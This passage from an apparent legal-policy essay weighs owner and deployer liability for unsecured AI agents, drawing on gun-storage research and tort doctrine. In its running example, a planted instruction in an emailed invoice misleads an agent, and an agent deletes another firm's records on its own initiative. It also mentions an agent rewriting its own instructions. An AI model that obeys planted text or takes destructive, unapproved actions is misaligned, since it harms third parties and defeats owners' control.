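An owner's liability would also depend on how the law words causation. The Crumbleys' conduct only had to be one cause of the deaths. When victims' families sued the school staff who had let Ethan return to class, the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld the staff's immunity. School employees lose that immunity only if their gross negligence was "the proximate cause", meaning the most direct one. Here, the most direct cause was the shooter. If a law made an agent's owner liable only when the owner's conduct was "the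 proximate cause" of the harm, it would protect almost every owner whose agent an intruder had used.

The convictions also don't mean that parents will answer for every dangerous thing they let a child use. A Michigan judge dismissed an involuntary manslaughter case against the mother of a teenage driver who killed an 18-year-old passenger in 2023. The victim's mother is appealing (Maxwell, 2026, *Grosse Pointe mother appeals dismissal of involuntary manslaughter case*).

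### A model clause for agents

A storage law for agents could read as follows. The amounts and time limits are only illustrations.

1. An owner must keep an AI agent secured if it can spend money, or can change or delete data that belongs to someone else.
2. An agent is secured if:
   - only people the owner has authorised can open its control page or command it directly;
   - it installs security updates automatically, or the owner installs them within 14 days of release;
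   - it has only the credentials and permissions that its current tasks require; and
   - it cannot delete another person's data or pay out more than $500 until a person has seen and approved that particular act.
3. An owner who knows or reasonably should know that the agent is unsecured must pay a fine of $250, whether or not anyone suffers harm.
4. If the breach was a cause of a loss, it proves that the owner owed a duty and was careless towards anyone whose money, accounts or data the agent had credentials for. That person may recover the cost of replacing lost data and the profit lost in the meantime.
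5. The owner is not liable under clause 4 if an intruder defeated a working login through a flaw for which no update existed, or if a deployer had agreed to secure the agent and the owner had no reason to doubt that it had. An intruder's crime is not otherwise a defense.

Clause 1 does not cover an agent that only drafts text for its owner. It would be excessive to fine a student for running an out-of-date agent that summarises lecture notes.

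The definition in clause 2 has to require more than a gun law's. Johns Hopkins researchers recommend that owners lock up every gun outside their "direct control", meaning on the person or within immediate reach, according to the Network for Public Health Law. The nearest equivalent for an agent is an owner watching it. Watching would not have helped PocketOS, whose database disappeared in about nine seconds, so clause 2 requires approval before the act.

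The owner should keep out anyone they have not authorised, whether an anonymous intruder or a former employee whose password still works. Planted instructions need different treatment because an agent doing a bookkeeper's work must read emails from strangers, and no owner can guarantee that it will ignore a command hidden in one. The limits on permissions and the approval step deal with that risk.

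If the law applied only after harm, as Florida's gun-storage law does, fines would be rare, because they would depend on proof of misuse and owners of exposed agents may never learn that someone has used them. A small fine for leaving an agent unsecured would be easier to enforce because a scan can find an open control page. Proving that the page let strangers in would take more than a scan, since many exposed pages still require a token. Prison seems too harsh a penalty for a settings error.

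Clause 4 would help the wholesaler most. It overrides the California rule on duty and lets the wholesaler recover its losses without a dispute over whether data is property. Because the clause is an exception to the rule on pure economic loss, it covers only people whose money, accounts or data the agent had credentials for. The wholesaler's customers could not use it to claim for late deliveries.

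Gun laws excuse the owner when a child gets the weapon through unlawful entry. In a law on agents, the same defense would excuse the owner every time an outsider took over an agent, since every such takeover is unlawful entry of some kind. Clause 5 therefore excuses the owner only if the intruder had to break through working security.

### The clause applied to the bookkeeper

In the takeover, the stranger found an open control page and used a flaw that a skipped update would have fixed. The bookkeeper broke two parts of clause 2, and the log connects both to the loss. The wholesaler would not have to argue about Traynor's comparison with lending a car or estimate the yearly chance of an intrusion.

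Suppose the developer had released the update nine days before the attack. The owner would have been within the 14-day limit, but she would still lose because the page was open. If she had also closed the page, and the stranger had reached the agent through a flaw that nobody had yet fixed, clause 5 would protect her.

When the emailed invoice misled the agent, nobody used the control page, and the skipped updates probably made no difference. A direct copy of a gun-storage law would not help the wholesaler, because no unauthorised person had taken control of the agent. Under the model clause, the wholesaler could rely on the missing approval step, but it would have to show that the bookkeeper would probably have refused a request to delete its order history. That should be easy if the request named the wholesaler and the number of records, and much harder if it only asked whether to continue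 tidying up.

The approval step would also decide the version in which the agent acts on its own initiative. The agent also had more power than it needed, since matching deliveries to invoices requires only reading the records. The bookkeeper could have asked for a login that could not delete anything, but the wholesaler issued the one that could, which may reduce how much the wholesaler recovers.

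The clause removes the need to argue about what a reasonable owner would have done, but in all three versions the wholesaler would still need the log to find out what happened.

### Where the comparison with guns fails

Locking a gun in a safe removes nearly all the danger because the gun does not act by itself, but an agent behind a perfect login can still erase a company's records. The owner decides what the agent can do without approval, and a statute can regulate that decision. Half of clause 2 then has little to do with gun storage. It is closer to a factory rule that requires a guard on a machine because the machine can injure someone while working normally.

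A lock is also simpler than computer security. A gun owner can see whether a safe is shut, but a self-employed bookkeeper may not know whether her agent has a dangerous flaw. At the pace of early 2026, researchers would publish nearly 90 new OpenClaw advisories during the clause's 14-day limit, so a legislature could not keep a list of them up to date.

A flexible standard would give the wholesaler little extra certainty, because a court applying it has to weigh much the same things as in an ordinary negligence case. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organisations that handle personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It would be better to keep the few precautions that an owner can check. The bookkeeper can tell whether automatic updates are on without understanding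 any of the advisories. A regulator could update the technical details, as California does by approving gun locks.

That works only if the developer provides automatic updates and a usable approval step. Even then, the official list will sometimes be out of date. Under § 16 of the Restatement (Third), a person who complies with a statute can still be found negligent, so an owner who followed the list but ignored a widely reported danger could still be liable.

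The most serious difference is whom the owner must guard against. Child-access laws rest on an adult's responsibility for children, who may not understand what a gun can do. An intruder is usually an adult who has chosen to commit a crime, and courts are normally reluctant to hold one adult liable for another's choice. However, by Everytown's count, 11 of the 26 states already require storage that keeps guns from adults who may not legally have them, such as people with certain convictions. California's home-storage rule covers anyone without authority to use the gun. So legislatures do sometimes require people to guard against criminals they have never met.

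They do so because guns kill people, and most unsecured agents threaten money and data. A legislature might reasonably decide that this lesser harm does not justify a new offense for everyone who installs an agent. It could drop the fine in clause 3 and keep clause 4, which would leave owners alone until someone suffered a loss. The argument for keeping the fine is that it could make owners secure their agents before anyone is harmed, which depends on whether gun-storage laws change what gun owners do.

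## Check whether storage laws change behaviour

There is no fine yet for leaving an AI agent unsecured, so the closest evidence comes from states that began to penalise careless gun storage. Nearly all of that evidence is about deaths. Researchers know far less about how people store their guns, because nobody has tracked it state by state over the years.

### RAND's rating

In January 2026 RAND ended a ten-year gun policy project with the fifth edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy*. This edition draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first (RAND, 2026).

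By 2020 RAND had given child-access-prevention laws its highest rating, "supportive evidence", for reducing accidental shootings. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) extended the rating to gun homicides and self-injuries among young people. RAND's *Will Charging the Parents of School Shooters Help Prevent School Shootings?* (2024) repeated it for suicides and homicides. The final edition keeps the rating for all three outcomes, according to We Are The Mighty, a military news site.

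The rating means that at least three studies without serious flaws, using at least two independent datasets, found effects in the same direction. It does not indicate how large the effect is. MacAllister and colleagues point out that the estimated reductions ranged from 10% to 76% in the studies of youth gun suicide that RAND reviewed in 2024.

### How far deaths fell, and under which laws

Because researchers can't assign gun laws to states at random, they compare the change in deaths in states that adopted a law with the change elsewhere over the same years. If deaths fall faster in the adopting states, the cause may be the law or something else that changed there at about the same time.

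Schell, Cefalu and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws*, made this comparison for the six years after each law took effect. They associated child-access laws with a 6% fall in gun deaths and put the chance of some reduction at 97%. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, extended the data to 2019, added three more classes of gun law and again found a 6% fall. Their 80% credible interval runs from 2% to 9%, meaning that under their model there is an 80% chance that the true figure lies in that range. Most studies report a wider 95% interval, which by a rough conversion would run from almost no reduction to about 11%. The second study does not independently confirm the first, because much the same team used much the same death records.

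A 6% fall in all gun deaths is surprisingly large for laws about children. About 39,000 people a year were dying from gunshots at the time, according to RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020), so a 6% fall would be about 2,300 lives. *Child Access Prevention Laws and Juvenile Firearm-Related Homicides* (Anderson, Sabia and Tekin, 2018) reports that 2,824 people aged 19 or under died from gun violence in 2015. If young people accounted for the whole reduction, the laws would have to prevent about four in five of their deaths, so many of the people saved would have to be adults. That is possible, because a locked gun is also harder for a burglar or a suicidal relative to reach, and because children sometimes shoot adults. But the size of the fall is also a reason to ask whether something else was reducing deaths in the same states.

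Azad, Monuteaux and colleagues (2020) avoid part of this difficulty by studying child victims. *Child Access Prevention Firearm Laws and Firearm Fatalities Among Children* covers nearly 14,000 gun deaths of children under 15 between 1991 and 2016. The researchers separated laws against recklessly giving a child a gun from laws against careless storage, and adjusted for gun ownership, crime and other gun laws. Careless-storage laws as a group were associated with 13% fewer gun deaths. The table breaks this result down by what has to happen before an adult is liable.

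| Type of law | All gun deaths | Accidental gun deaths | All deaths without guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessly giving a child a gun | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Careless storage, once a child uses the gun | 9% lower | No clear change | 5% lower |
| Careless storage, once a child gets the gun | 13% lower | No clear change | No clear change |
| Careless storage, if a child could get the gun | 28% lower | 59% lower | 15% lower |

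The laws that apply before anything has gone wrong look the most effective, but the last column suggests that this overstates their effect. Under the strictest laws, deaths without guns were also 15% lower, and accidental deaths without guns were 14% lower. A gun-storage law cannot prevent drownings or car crashes, so those states were probably becoming safer for children in other ways. If the same influences reduced gun deaths in the same proportion, the reduction due to the strictest laws falls from 28% to about 15% for all gun deaths (0.72 ÷ 0.85 = 0.85), but only from 59% to about 52% for accidental ones (0.41 ÷ 0.86 = 0.48).

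The group result is less stable, because the reductions in suicides and accidental deaths were no longer statistically significant when Azad and colleagues compared states that had careless-storage laws with only those states that had no child-access law.

Older research on accidental shootings offers weak evidence that the penalty also matters. *Reexamining the association between child access prevention gun laws and unintentional shooting* (Webster and Starnes, 2000) pooled data from 1979 to 1997 and found that the 15 states with a law had 17% fewer accidental gun deaths of children than expected. Florida had 51% fewer, while the other 14 states showed no statistically significant effect, either separately or together. Florida was one of only three states that allowed prosecutors to charge a violation as a felony, which may explain its result, but the other two did not show a similar effect.

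*The effect of child access prevention laws on unintentional child firearm fatalities* (Hepburn and colleagues, 2006) added three years of data and found significant reductions in Florida and California, and a larger effect in states that allowed felony charges. *The Science of Gun Policy* (Morral, Ramchand and colleagues, 2018) cited some evidence of this kind when it recommended felony penalties.

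With so few states, it is impossible to separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of other differences between them. In 1989 Florida became the first state to penalise careless storage, and the publicity may have mattered as much as the threat of prison. Florida's law also imposes no penalty for storage alone, so its large reduction does not fit the pattern in which laws that apply earlier have larger effects.

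Anderson and colleagues studied the young people who fired the guns, using FBI records of homicides by 12- to 17-year-olds from 1985 to 2013. They found that child-access laws were associated with 19% fewer gun homicides, a result driven by states that penalise negligent storage. The estimate was 31% before any adjustment, 25% after the researchers allowed for differences such as income and policing, and 19% after they allowed for each state's own long-term trend. It is sensitive to these choices but remained statistically significant throughout. Gun homicides by this age group did not clearly decline in the years just before the laws took effect.

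Earlier, in 2001, the economists Lott and Whitley had instead found that murders, rapes and robberies rose after states passed these laws, which would fit the argument that a locked gun is little use against an intruder. Anderson and colleagues report that Pepper later reanalysed the work, found the results sensitive to the choice of statistical model, and could not reproduce some of them.

### Suicides the laws should not have prevented

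Anderson and colleagues also checked two outcomes that a storage law should not affect. Gun homicides by adults did not fall, and neither did homicides that juveniles committed without guns. Statisticians call such a check a negative control. If people who had a flu vaccine also broke fewer legs, for example, they were probably more careful or healthier to begin with, and that difference might explain some of their lower rate of flu.

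MacAllister and colleagues applied this reasoning to suicide and found much weaker support for the laws. They began with a 2021 study by Kivisto and colleagues, which estimated a rate ratio of 0.87 for gun suicide among adolescents, meaning the rate was 13% lower than expected without the law. The same study found that adolescent suicides by other methods were 9% lower and adult gun suicides 6% lower. A storage law does not restrict other methods, and it should make little difference to adults, because most adults who die by gun suicide own the gun and can open their own safe.

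The correction assumes that some unknown factor lowered all the suicide rates in the same proportion. If the laws have no effect on suicide by other methods, the ratio for those deaths, 0.913, reflects only that factor. Dividing the estimate for guns, 0.87, by 0.913 removes the factor and gives about 0.95. Dividing by the adult ratio of 0.944 instead gives about 0.92.

| Assumption | Rate ratio | 95% interval | Fewer adolescent gun suicides |
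|---|---|---|---|
| No correction needed | 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.97 | 13% |
| The laws do not affect adolescent suicide by other methods | 0.95 | 0.85 to 1.07 | 5% |
| The laws do not affect adult gun suicide | 0.92 | 0.82 to 1.03 | 8% |

Both corrected intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. They are equally compatible with a 15% reduction, and the best estimate in each row is still a reduction. The correction is also uncertain, because the ratio for other methods could plausibly be as high as 0.988, which would leave the original estimate almost unchanged, or as low as 0.843, which would eliminate the benefit.

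Defenders of the laws could reply that one suicide can prompt others, so a law that prevented gun suicides might indirectly reduce suicides by other methods. MacAllister and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this indirect effect, and that it should be much smaller than the direct one. The 9% fall in suicides by other methods is not much smaller than the 13% fall in gun suicides.

Another reply is that locking up a gun to protect a child also protects adults in the home who do not own it. But only about 10% of US adults live with a gun they do not own, and they are mostly women, while most adult gun suicides are by men. It is therefore hard to explain by storage why Kivisto's team and Schell's team both found nearly the same protective effect for adults as for adolescents.

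A better reply is that other influences may not change gun suicides and suicides by other methods in equal proportion. Suppose a state expanded mental health care for teenagers in the same year that it passed a storage law, and the care prevented a larger share of suicides by other methods than of gun suicides. Dividing by the ratio for other methods would then understate the law's effect. MacAllister and colleagues suggest that future work should allow for influences that affect the outcomes differently.

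They also reworked only one study, because the others in RAND's review had not published all the necessary figures. In a related 2020 estimate, Schell and colleagues calculated that if every state had had a child-access law, the country would have had 1,075 fewer gun suicides over six years, but also 805 fewer suicides by other methods, which looks like the same problem.

The challenge is therefore strong for suicide but weaker for the other outcomes. Hepburn and colleagues found no sign that the laws affected accidental gun deaths among people aged 55 to 74, who seldom live with young children. Given this result and the homicide checks, the laws' better-supported benefits are fewer accidental shootings of children and fewer gun homicides by teenagers.

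### Whether owners know the law and expect prosecution

RAND economist Rosanna Smart said in Ideastream Public Media's *Rigorous Research On Gun Policies Still In Short Supply* that RAND's review did not examine why storage laws have an effect. If they work by deterrence, owners must know about the law, think prosecution likely enough to matter and change how they store their guns. The lock must then keep the child from getting the gun. There is some evidence on each step, and most of it is discouraging.

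Many gun owners do not know that their state has a child-access law. Rowhani-Rahbar, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge of State Gun Laws Among US Adults in Gun-Owning Households*, analysed a 2019 national survey that included 2,950 gun owners. In states with a child-access law, 36.7% of owners knew about it, 48.1% were unsure and 15.3% thought their state had none. In states without one, 18.1% wrongly believed they had one, so some of the correct answers in the first group were probably guesses or assumptions. The difference between the two groups suggests that about one owner in five learns of the law when a state passes one.

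Prosecution is common only after a child has died. USA Today and the Associated Press (2017) counted 152 children who died in accidental shootings from 2014 to 2016. The Trace (2018) reports that 72 of those cases, just under half, led to a prosecution. Anderson and colleagues note that parents with a felony conviction almost always faced charges. But federal law generally bars felons from having guns at all, so some of those charges may have had little to do with storage.

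Gun owners are much less likely to be prosecuted when nobody has died. NBC DFW reported just over 200 arrests and 61 convictions under Texas's storage law in the years after it took effect in 1995. Axios' *St. Paul landmark ordinance on gun storage yields no charges* (2024) reported that a new storage ordinance in St. Paul, Minnesota, led to no charges in its first seven months. Michigan prosecutors have been more successful in the cases they chose to bring. Everytown found that 22 of 28 people prosecuted under the state's new storage law were convicted, but that charging was uneven from county to county.

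A law might still work without many prosecutions. St. Paul's mayor, Melvin Carter, told Axios that the main goal was to educate gun owners. Jon Vernick, a gun-policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *What is Detroit doing to address child shootings?* (The Christian Science Monitor) that people learn from a well-publicised law what society expects of them, and that an occasional publicised prosecution can make a difference. This is plausible, and it might explain Florida. But it depends on people hearing about the law, and most gun owners in the 2019 survey either had not or were not sure.

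### Whether owners lock up their guns

A 2022 study by Miller and colleagues, cited by MacAllister and colleagues, found that owners in states with a child-access law were no more likely to secure their guns than owners elsewhere. In *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US*, Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues (2026) found that nearly a third of the 2,264 gun owners in a 2023 survey kept at least one gun loaded and unlocked. This was less common in states with a child-access law, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the owners and places. Only the most stringent laws were still associated with safer storage, which fits the results of Azad and colleagues on children's deaths.

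These surveys do not rule out a small effect. Suppose a law led one in twenty owners who keep a loaded gun unlocked to lock it up. The share of owners with a loaded, unlocked gun would fall from about 33% to 31%, a difference that a survey of this size could not reliably detect. That change could still modestly reduce deaths, especially if the households that began locking up their guns were the ones with children.

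A strict law may also change what owners tell an interviewer without changing where they keep the gun. Evidence from children is useful because they have less reason than their parents to hide how the gun was stored. In separate research, Anderson and Sabia used surveys of high school students from 1993 to 2013 and found that the share who had carried a gun in the past month was almost 20% lower under child-access laws. The effect again came from states with negligent-storage laws.

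Storage can also improve for other reasons. Conrick, Banks and colleagues (2025), in *Household Firearm Storage Practices*, found that the share of gun-owning households in Washington State with every gun locked and unloaded rose from 34.9% in 2013 to 48.8% in 2022. The state passed a storage law in 2019, but it also ran publicity campaigns, and the researchers did not design the study to test the law. Storage improved at almost the same rate in homes with and without children. Anyone comparing storage before and after the law, starting from 2013, could easily attribute the whole increase to it.

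Locking a gun may not keep it out of an adolescent's reach. MacAllister and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a quarter of adolescents from homes where every gun was locked said they could get a loaded one in less than five minutes. Most of their parents thought they could never do so without an adult's help.

### What carries over to AI agents

The fall in homicides by teenagers is the gun result most relevant to a takeover, because in both cases someone takes a dangerous thing without permission and uses it against other people. But we can't predict what would happen with agents from the size of that fall. A careful parent can keep a gun from one or two children in the house, but anyone on the internet can reach an agent's control page, and an intruder who fails at one page can try another.

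The owners' motives differ too. Most parents already want to keep their children away from a gun, so a storage law mainly has to change the behaviour of those who are careless or think the danger is remote. The bookkeeper has some reason to secure her agent, because she has her own passwords and money to protect, but she has much less reason to worry about the wholesaler's records. A law that makes her pay for the wholesaler's loss could therefore have more room to change behaviour than a gun law does. Whether it would change anything depends on how likely she thinks she is to be made to pay.

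In the earlier example, precautions costing $300 a year avoided $3,000 in expected losses. If victims could trace only one takeover in ten to the unsecured agent, the precautions would reduce the owner's expected bill by $300, just enough to cover their cost. If victims traced one in twenty, an owner who considered only her own finances would leave the agent unsecured, even though securing it would be better for everyone overall. The $250 fine in the model clause does little to change this, because a one-in-five chance of a single fine each year adds only $50 to what she would expect to save by securing the agent. The fine would mainly be useful for making owners aware of what the law expects, which requires that they hear about it.

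It is easier to tell agent owners about the law than gun owners, who may have inherited their guns decades before it changed. Agent software could display the rule when the owner first opens the control page to other machines, and again whenever a security update is overdue. A warning in the documentation is not enough, since OpenClaw had one and tens of thousands of control pages still ended up on the internet.

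The gun studies give some support to fining owners who leave an agent unsecured, even before it causes harm, because the strictest storage laws have the best results on both children's deaths and safe storage. The studies don't support a law that covers only recklessness, which would exempt every owner who never checked whether strangers could access the agent.

### Notices, quarantine and safer defaults

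Computer security has better evidence than gun policy on what makes people secure a device, because researchers can run experiments. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw that let strangers read secrets from the memory of web servers. Durumeric and colleagues (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014) identified operators whose servers were still vulnerable weeks later. They emailed a random half of them at once and the other half later. After about a week, 39.5% of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the second. A private warning with no legal force therefore raised the patching rate, though most of the operators who received one had still not patched.

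Those were mostly professional operators, and householders respond less well to email. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin and colleagues (2019) worked with a Dutch internet provider whose customers owned cameras, recorders and other devices infected with Mirai, a program that uses them to attack other people. The harm fell mainly on strangers, much as it does when an intruder uses somebody's agent. The researchers randomly assigned 220 customers to different treatments. Some received an email. Others were quarantined, meaning the provider cut off most of their internet access and showed them a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. A control group heard nothing.

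Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers had removed the infection. Emailing customers had no observable effect compared with not warning them. The infection also disappeared from 58% to 74% of the devices whose owners nobody had warned, in the control group and two other networks, probably in part because restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory. Quarantine therefore added between 18 and 34 percentage points. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited it with the full 92%. The suicide research needed a comparison group for the same reason, but here the researchers could build one into the experiment.

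Many customers misunderstood the problem. Some ran antivirus software on a computer when the infected device was a camera, yet the infection still went away. This result is encouraging for a self-employed bookkeeper, who may also misunderstand a security notice. Quarantine gets her attention at once, gives her a specific task and ends when she has done it.

A hosting company could do the same by closing the public control page of any agent without a working login until the owner sets one up. The wholesaler's records would be safer within minutes, without a court having to find anybody. When the agent runs on a laptop, the internet provider would have to act, and Çetin and colleagues note that providers have weak incentives to do so. Quarantine could also harm people who have nothing to do with the security fault, for example by cutting off an agent that schedules hospital appointments. An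 open control page is easier to fix than a Mirai infection is to detect, but it is weaker evidence that anything is wrong, since many exposed pages still require a token.

Safer defaults require even less from owners, who don't have to read a notice or know about a law. In 2021 Google began turning on two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, for users who had not asked for it. By February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million people and reported a 50% drop in compromised accounts among them. Google published no control group with this figure, so some of the drop may have had other causes.

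OpenClaw's login requirement for gateways open to other machines is a default of this kind. But a default protects only people whose version includes it, and most of the active control pages in SecurityScorecard's February scan still carried one of the project's earlier names, which suggests they were running old versions. Automatic updates would bring a safer default to old installations, so they may be the most valuable item in the model clause.

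Most of this evidence is about keeping strangers out. It is less relevant when a planted invoice misleads an agent, or when an agent deletes records on its own initiative. In those cases, the useful default is for the agent to ask for approval before doing anything irreversible. Owners may find these requests annoying and switch them off. MJ Rathbun's owner told the agent not to ask before responding, and the experiments on notices and quarantine don't show how many other owners would do the same.

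### How to tell whether an agent law works

A state that passed a storage law for AI agents could learn more about the law's effect than states have learned about their gun storage laws. Scans can count exposed control pages every week, whereas gun researchers have to rely on death records and occasional surveys. The count would have to begin well before the law took effect, because the number of exposed OpenClaw pages has changed by tens of thousands within months without any change in the law.

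A study of a law on agents would also need a negative control. Exposed databases could serve, since the law should not affect them but better security habits would. If open control pages fell by 30% in the state after the law and exposed databases fell by 25%, the correction that MacAllister and colleagues used would give 0.70 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.93, so roughly a 7% reduction could be attributed to the law. The comparison would be rough, because internet addresses do not always reveal which state a machine is in and an owner can rent a server elsewhere. It would be more reliable if regulators sent the first notices to a random half of the exposed owners, as the Heartbleed researchers did, and counted how many pages in each half were still open a month later.

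## Decide whether the deployer answers for the agent as for an employee

A self-employed bookkeeper may be unable to pay $200,000, so the wholesaler will also consider a claim against the business that deployed her agent. If a human clerk had carelessly erased the records, the clerk's employer would probably have to pay, even if the employer had been careful. The wholesaler wants a court to treat the deployer of an AI agent the same way.

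### When an employer pays for an employee's wrong

The wholesaler would start with the relationship between the deployer and the agent. American courts use the control test, which is met if the employer has the right to direct how the work is done, even if it never does so. English courts also accept relationships that closely resemble employment. The employee must then have committed a wrong, such as negligence, within the scope of the work.

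Most disputes are about whether the employee was acting within the scope of employment. In the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian in London, perhaps on his way to visit a friend. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had only gone out of his way while on the master's business, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own". American lawyers call the smaller departure a detour, such as when a delivery driver goes three streets out of the way for a sandwich. Taking the van to the seaside for the weekend would be a frolic.

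An employee can disobey orders and still be acting within the scope of employment, which leaves the employer liable. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across a rival's bus to block it, despite his employer's written instructions not to. The employer was liable because the driver was still doing his job, though badly. Some American courts go further and hold employers liable even when the act did not serve the employer's purposes. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor came back drunk from shore leave and turned the wheels that let water into the dry dock holding his ship. The government had to pay for the damaged dock because harm of that general kind was a foreseeable risk of having a crew there.

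By these standards, few agents go on frolics. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) asked an agent to build a small web service with a login, then sabotaged its work with missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. This was one coding task, so the result may not hold for an agent that runs for weeks and rewrites its own instructions, as MJ Rathbun did. The result fits the bookkeeper's case, in which the agent erased the records to finish the reconciliation, which would be within the scope of the work if a clerk had done it.

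### The missing wrongdoer

Treating the deployer like an employer is difficult because software cannot commit a tort. Section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency defines a person as an individual, an organisation or another entity that can have legal rights and obligations. According to the official commentary, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, and the deployer has no wrongdoer to answer for.

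The fact that nobody can sue the agent does not by itself rule out holding the deployer liable. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), a driver injured his own wife while working. New York law did not let her sue her husband, but the state's highest court let her sue his employer, because his immunity did not make his driving lawful. A court that wanted to extend employer liability to software could rely on this case. It would still have to decide whether the agent had done something wrong, and the simplest test is whether a reasonably careful clerk would have erased the records. Ayres and Balkin favour objective standards like this for AI because such standards do not depend on intent.

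### Three ways to reach the deployer

The Restatement treats the agent as a tool, so whatever it does in the deployer's service is the deployer's own act. No one other than the deployer then needs to have done wrong. The deployer also loses the frolic defense, because a tool cannot leave its work to pursue business of its own. But people are not liable for everything their tools do. If a well-maintained crane drops its load and nobody was careless, a negligence claim against the operator fails. The wholesaler would therefore have to prove that the deployer was careless in testing, limiting or supervising the agent.

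Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, would extend the employer's rule to AI systems by comparing them to "judgment-proof" employees, who cannot pay damages. The human principal would pay without proof of carelessness. Lior reasons that a victim can do little to guard against somebody else's AI, while the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the AI. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) calls such an extension plausible, though American courts have not yet adopted it.

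Lior acknowledges that it can be hard to identify the principal. With a hosted agent, for example, the bookkeeper decides what work the agent does, while the hosting company may control the settings that determine how it works. English law faced a similar problem in *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), where a harbour board hired out a crane with its driver, who then injured someone. The board was liable because the hirer told the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. On that reasoning, the hosting company might be the employer if it controlled the agent's permissions and approval steps. If it only rented out a server and the bookkeeper chose every setting, she would be the employer.

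Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find intent, since they infer it from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. A court could likewise infer intent from an AI agent's conduct and assign it to a human or a firm. They propose five factors, which Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) summarise in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*: how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where the deployer used it. Lee and colleagues note that no court has adopted these factors as a test.

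Intent could matter a great deal to the wholesaler, because the bookkeeper's carelessness alone cannot support a claim for conversion. If a court attributed the agent's deliberate deletion to the deployer, the wholesaler could claim conversion in states that apply it to electronic records, and avoid the rule on pure economic loss. But this would be a large step, because the court would be treating a firm that wanted its accounts reconciled as if it had intentionally destroyed another company's records.

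| | Agent acts on its own initiative | Invoice misleads the agent | Stranger takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as a tool | Deployer liable if careless in testing, limiting or supervising it | Deployer liable if careless in letting it read strangers' emails while it could delete records | The act is the intruder's; deployer liable only if careless about security |
| Employer's rule by analogy | Deployer liable without carelessness of its own, if a careful clerk would not have done it | The same, as for a clerk who carelessly pays a forged invoice | Not liable as an employer, because the agent was doing the intruder's work |
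| Attributed intent | The deletion may count as the deployer's intentional act | Possibly the same, because an honest mistake is usually no defense to conversion | The intent is the intruder's |

All three give much the same result when an intruder takes over the agent, and the wholesaler must then go back to ordinary negligence and its arguments about open control pages. The results differ when no intruder gave the order.

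The best argument for Lior's rule is that a firm would have been liable for a clerk's careless deletion even if the firm itself was not at fault, and it should not escape that liability by replacing the clerk with software. The tool approach often leads to the same result, since a deployer whose agent can erase another company's records has usually been careless somewhere, but it would not hold a careful deployer liable. For now, though, the safest prediction is that an American court would treat the agent as a tool.

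### California's AB 316

In California, a deployer cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to the text of AB 316 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly caused harm.

Under the statute, a defendant may still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Business groups had worried that the bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis records that amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defenses and evidence remained available.

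The bill's practical effect may be modest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with the argument the bill prohibits, and noted that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. Baker Botts, a law firm, infers that accountability shifts to those who built, modified or deployed the system, but the bill only removes an excuse. It does not say which of these parties is liable and, as Lee and colleagues note, it does not create strict liability.

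AB 316 hardly matters if an intruder took over the agent, because the deployer would blame the intruder and not the AI. If the agent acted on its own initiative, AB 316 would prevent the deployer from using the agent's autonomy as a defense, but the deployer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion.

If California courts adopted Lior's analogy, a deployer might argue that the agent had gone on a frolic, outside the scope of its work. Yao would allow that argument when an agent drifts from its owner's goal. It closely resembles a claim that the AI autonomously caused the harm, but the deployer could reply that scope of work is part of what the plaintiff must prove, not a defense. No court appears to have decided the point.

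### The UK legal statement

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It covers harm that nobody intended. It does not bind judges, although Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects it to be persuasive.

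The statement rejects vicarious liability for an AI system, because a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable. An employer can still be liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using AI. The final version adds an exception for non-delegable duties, which a party still owes after giving the work to someone else. A hospital's duty to treat its patients safely is an example. If an AI system causes the harm that this duty exists to prevent, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not careless to use the system. The wholesaler probably cannot use this exception, because English courts recognise few non-delegable duties and keeping a supplier's records safe is not an established one.

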